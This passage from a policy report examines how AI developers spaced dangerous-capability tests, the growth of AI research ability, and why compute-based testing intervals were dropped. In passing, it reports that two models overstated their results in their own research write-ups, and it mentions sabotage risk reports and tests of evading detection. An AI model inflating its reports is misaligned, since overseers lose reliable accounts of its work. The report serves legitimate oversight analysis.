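METR then measured several models from early 2026, ending in May with an early version of Mythos Preview. On the same day, it added its warning about estimates above 16 hours. The timing fits the earlier trend. Doubling every 89 to 131 days from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon would reach 16 hours between mid-April and mid-June 2026. By August, METR had published no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the series has gaps as well as an upper limit.

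A model's horizon can also understate or overstate its danger. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a short horizon may therefore be completely reliable at the one long task an attacker needs. But METR's tasks are tidy and come with clear instructions, and models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge its overall quality.

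### AI research ability

Developers worry that models that can do AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In a pilot risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed it. The same model was too close to call on another threshold.

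By February 2026, the research threshold was in doubt too. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of research ability. On one test, which involved making code run faster on AI chips, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with new supporting software, passing the 300-fold mark considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Its speed-up under the standard set-up was less than half as large and fell below the mark, so whether the model passed depended on elicitation alone.

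Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher in their own field or was likely to within three months. When the company contacted them, they turned out to have had an easier or different standard in mind, or they became more pessimistic on reflection. In the end, none of the 16 believed that better supporting software could make the model such a replacement within three months. Anthropic classified the model as below the threshold but acknowledged that it was hard to cleanly rule out that the model had reached it. In biology, similar doubt about Opus 4 had led the company to strengthen its protections.

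Two studies from October 2026 suggest that research ability is growing quickly but unevenly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while the same coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 6 in the four to eight months that a fourfold increase in effective compute takes.

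Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) posed a harder problem, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their higher scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

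The studies are compatible, because choosing the next experiment well is only one part of finding a new idea. They would still give a developer opposite impressions of how close a model is to the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but one achieved several times as much as the other on Epoch AI's problem. A single problem can exaggerate such a difference.

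OpenAI's ratings are similarly uneven. In August 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as having reached its "High" level in hacking and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

### One interval for abilities that move at different speeds

GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were 3.9 times GPT-5.6 Sol's on Irregular's hacking scenarios and 1.2 times on the virology test. On the logarithmic scale that the S-curve formula uses, the hacking gain was about eight times as large as the virology gain. Part of the difference may come from how steep each test's S-curve is. Hacking skills also improved unevenly. On Irregular's short tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

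A developer that sets one buffer for all these abilities has to assume how fast each one grows with effective compute. Suppose it places every warning test so that an ability would normally need sixfold growth in effective compute to get from the test to the danger point. If one ability grows k times as fast on a logarithmic scale, its real buffer is 6^(1/k). The earlier formula for the chance of reaching the danger point without a warning then gives these results.

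| Speed compared with the assumption (k) | Real buffer | Missed with tests at every doubling | Missed with a fourfold interval | Missed with a sixfold interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 6-fold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 times | 4.2-fold | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 3.3-fold | 0% | 14% | 33% |
| 2 times | 2.4-fold | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 times | 1.8-fold | 14% | 57% | 67% |

A fourfold interval stops being safe once an ability grows about 1.3 times as fast as the developer assumed. Given all the evidence here, growth rates could plausibly differ that much between abilities, even if most of the eightfold gap between hacking and virology comes from the tests.

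The obvious remedy is a separate buffer for each ability, with a wider one for whichever grows fastest, but it is hard to predict which one that will be. In May 2025, biology was the first field where Anthropic lost confidence that its model was safe. In early 2026, the largest measured jump was in hacking, and the company's tests of AI research stopped giving useful results at about the same time.

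The abilities also differ in how long good evidence takes to collect. Automated hacking tests can run on every release, and measuring a time horizon takes a week or two. The only large laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Shorter intervals would help little when evidence takes that long. Ho and Berg suggested running thorough laboratory studies on a regular schedule, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. At recent growth rates, effective compute grows about fourfold in six months, so each study would probably describe a model its developer had already replaced.

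## How the intervals worked in practice and why they were dropped

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted missing one testing deadline, which the calendar rule had set. Within 18 months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all removed their compute intervals.

### The first year

Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It said staff used the extra days to improve elicitation and that the lapse posed minimal risk. It also blamed the policy's ambiguous definition of the interval. A commenter on the revised policy thought the old wording required a developer to finish each round within three months of the last, which is hard to plan when nobody knows how long the tests will take.

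Other admissions in the review matter more for the fourfold rule. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might later need quantitative predictions. In that field, Anthropic therefore tested on schedule without a reliable estimate of how far its models were from the danger point.

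Anthropic's own estimates suggest why the calendar rule mattered more than the compute rule. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critique by a writer who compares AI companies' commitments, quotes them from the 2024 policy. Anthropic estimated yearly growth from 2018 to 2024 at 4.2-fold for training compute, 2.8-fold for better algorithms and, informally, threefold for post-training. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year.

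The fourfold rule of 2024 excluded post-training, so only the first two factors count towards it. Together they multiply to about 11.8-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 6.7 months, so a three-month limit would be reached well before it and a six-month limit slightly before it. These figures are averages, and a single large training run could pass the fourfold mark much sooner.

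When Anthropic mentioned the fourfold rule in its release documents, it was often explaining why a model didn't need a full round of tests. It gave this explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, but still ran some tests on both. Tests of a large new model such as Claude Opus 4 are weaker evidence of the rule's effect, because a company that tests before major releases would have run them whether or not effective compute had quadrupled.

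By late 2025 Anthropic was also using a trigger based on capabilities rather than compute. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The company made this promise because of growing doubt about the AI research threshold. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### The change of October 2024

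The 2024 policy kept the fourfold interval but doubled the calendar period for post-training gains to six months. Anthropic explained that a three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough for confident predictions about "the precise buffer we should require". It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results.

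Anthropic originally chose the fourfold interval to fit inside the sixfold buffer. Without a stated buffer, outsiders could no longer work out how much effective compute could still grow after a missed warning before reaching the danger point.

At Anthropic's estimated average growth of 35-fold a year, effective compute including post-training rises 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. The six-month period therefore allowed for growth almost equal to the entire former buffer. Stein-Perlman suspected that post-training gains were smaller than the company assumed. If so, total growth between tests would also have been smaller.

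Stein-Perlman thought six months was reasonable for the time being but considered the new wording weaker than the original rule. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, and carry out a new one if so. The policy did not define "routinely". If it meant every two months, the company could check at five and a half months, find that no tests were due, and not check again until seven and a half months. At Anthropic's average growth rate, effective compute would have risen about ninefold by then.

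An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already meant at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention, but wanted a promise that outsiders could cite and compare with other companies' promises. They largely agreed about what Anthropic would do, but not about whether the text bound it to do so.

Stein-Perlman also expected a six-month rule to become inadequate as models approached dangerous levels. Testing the final version of each model before release would be safer, but it would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests. Anthropic had given a similar reason for abandoning the three-month schedule.

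### When the numbers disappeared

| Developer and number | Last set out in | Gone by | Replacement | Reason given for removing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sixfold buffer | September 2023 | October 2024 | Informal estimates | Testing was too immature to predict a precise buffer |
| Google DeepMind's sixfold interval | May 2024 | February 2025 | "Regularly", then assessments tied to external releases | None |
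| OpenAI's twofold trigger | December 2023 | April 2025 | No stated compute interval | None |
| Anthropic's fourfold interval | May 2025 | February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra updates for much stronger models | None |

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google wrote that it intended to regularly test its most powerful models and any others that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It would assess models before and during training "where appropriate". Google used footnotes to explain why it dropped one category of risk and reorganised its protections, but it did not explain why it removed the sixfold figure.

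Version 3.0, from September 2025, tied assessments to product releases. Google would assess a new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and later versions of the model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google assesses a later version only if it also judges the improvement large enough to undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so a product built on a new run normally gets a full assessment before release, however much compute the run used.

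Google's safety buffer, once at least sixfold, now has to cover whatever gain the next model brings, which the company cannot know in advance.

OpenAI dropped the twofold compute trigger from its April 2025 framework. The company could by then improve models without major new training runs, which made a compute trigger less useful, but it did not give this as the reason.

Anthropic's fourfold rule lasted until version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, what protections they have and how much risk remains. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish an analysis of what has changed. The new phrase has no numerical threshold, unlike the earlier "notably more capable".

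The new deadlines also concern publication. The reports must include evidence about capabilities, which requires testing, but the policy does not limit how much a model may grow between tests. At the growth rates estimated earlier, effective compute rises threefold to sevenfold in six months, so a company that took the full six months could have passed one fourfold step, but not two.

Naver still had its sixfold rule when METR compared company policies in December 2025. Naver also plans quarterly tests, so the rule would matter only if its models improved sixfold within three months.

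### Two explanations for the removals

Developers may have dropped the intervals because they found effective compute uninformative, or because fourfold and sixfold steps were too coarse. Anthropic's reason for abandoning the buffer supports the first explanation, since a distance in effective compute means little if nobody can say how close a test score is to danger. Anthropic also stopped using effective compute to define dangerously fast AI research. In 2024 it had set that threshold at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year, but by April 2026 it defined the threshold by the pace of progress in "aggregate AI capabilities".

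There is much less evidence that developers considered the steps too coarse. Neither Anthropic nor Google said so, and Anthropic explained its 2024 schedule change by saying it wanted fewer, better tests. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic described a problem that shorter intervals would not have solved: quick biology tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high, and laboratory trials ended only after stronger models were available.

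Alternatively, testing each major release may have made a separate compute rule redundant. This fits well with Google's later frameworks, which tie an assessment to the first external release. It also fits the recent pace of releases, which is fast enough that a developer testing every product would test several times within a fourfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic's intervals were often redundant in practice because the company ran tests that its policy did not require. However, version 3.0 of the policy does not promise full tests for every release, and Anthropic states that it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model.

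Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment may explain more than either account. As long as a warning could force the company to stop training, the spacing of tests determined whether the warning came in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original policy format and led Anthropic's rewrite, defended giving up this kind of commitment. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because a different finding could have required a damaging pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

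A precise limit on growth between tests was less useful once a warning no longer led to a promised pause. This is an inference, since Karnofsky's long account of the rewrite does not discuss the fourfold interval, and Anthropic's announcement gives other reasons for the new policy: ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

Outside reviewers also paid the interval little attention. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists the loss of the pause commitment, weaker promises on future security and redefined thresholds among the main changes, but does not mention the fourfold rule.

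### Models in training and models used only inside the company

A rule that requires testing only at release can leave a model untested until training is over, despite the risks of theft and internal use. As written, Anthropic's 2023 rule would have covered this gap by requiring tests at each fourfold increase in compute. If GPT-4 had been fully tested, a run as large as GPT-4.5's, with roughly 12 to 57 times GPT-4's compute, would pass one or two of these fourfold increases, or three to five doublings, before it ended.

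Google still allows for earlier tests. It says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, on various versions of a model, but its framework sets no amount of growth that requires testing an unfinished model. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google requires safeguards on its use only if it is released externally, though the rules on protecting its weights also apply during development. Google's rules on AI research and misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, also cover high-risk internal use.

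In February 2026, Anthropic's new policy explicitly covered any model in internal use that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. By July, the company had limited this coverage to risks from misalignment and automated research. A model that only staff can use is unlikely to help an outsider build a weapon unless someone steals it, so the narrower rule depends heavily on security.

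Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a qualifying internal model after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. It may make that determination some time after staff begin using the model. Staff were already widely using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

The comparison that triggers these extra updates can also miss gradual progress. Since mid-2026, Anthropic has compared each new public model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in release documents. If it publishes such an analysis for every model, a series of small improvements may never produce a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the earlier ones. The regular Risk Reports would still cover the total change, though they can describe the company's models as they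 were up to 30 days before publication.

Williams and Freund nevertheless consider the reports a meaningful improvement in transparency, especially for internal models, and note that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The old fourfold rule applied to every model in training, but outsiders could check little because Anthropic measured effective compute itself and did not publish the figures. The Risk Reports give outsiders more information, though Anthropic still decides which internal models qualify.
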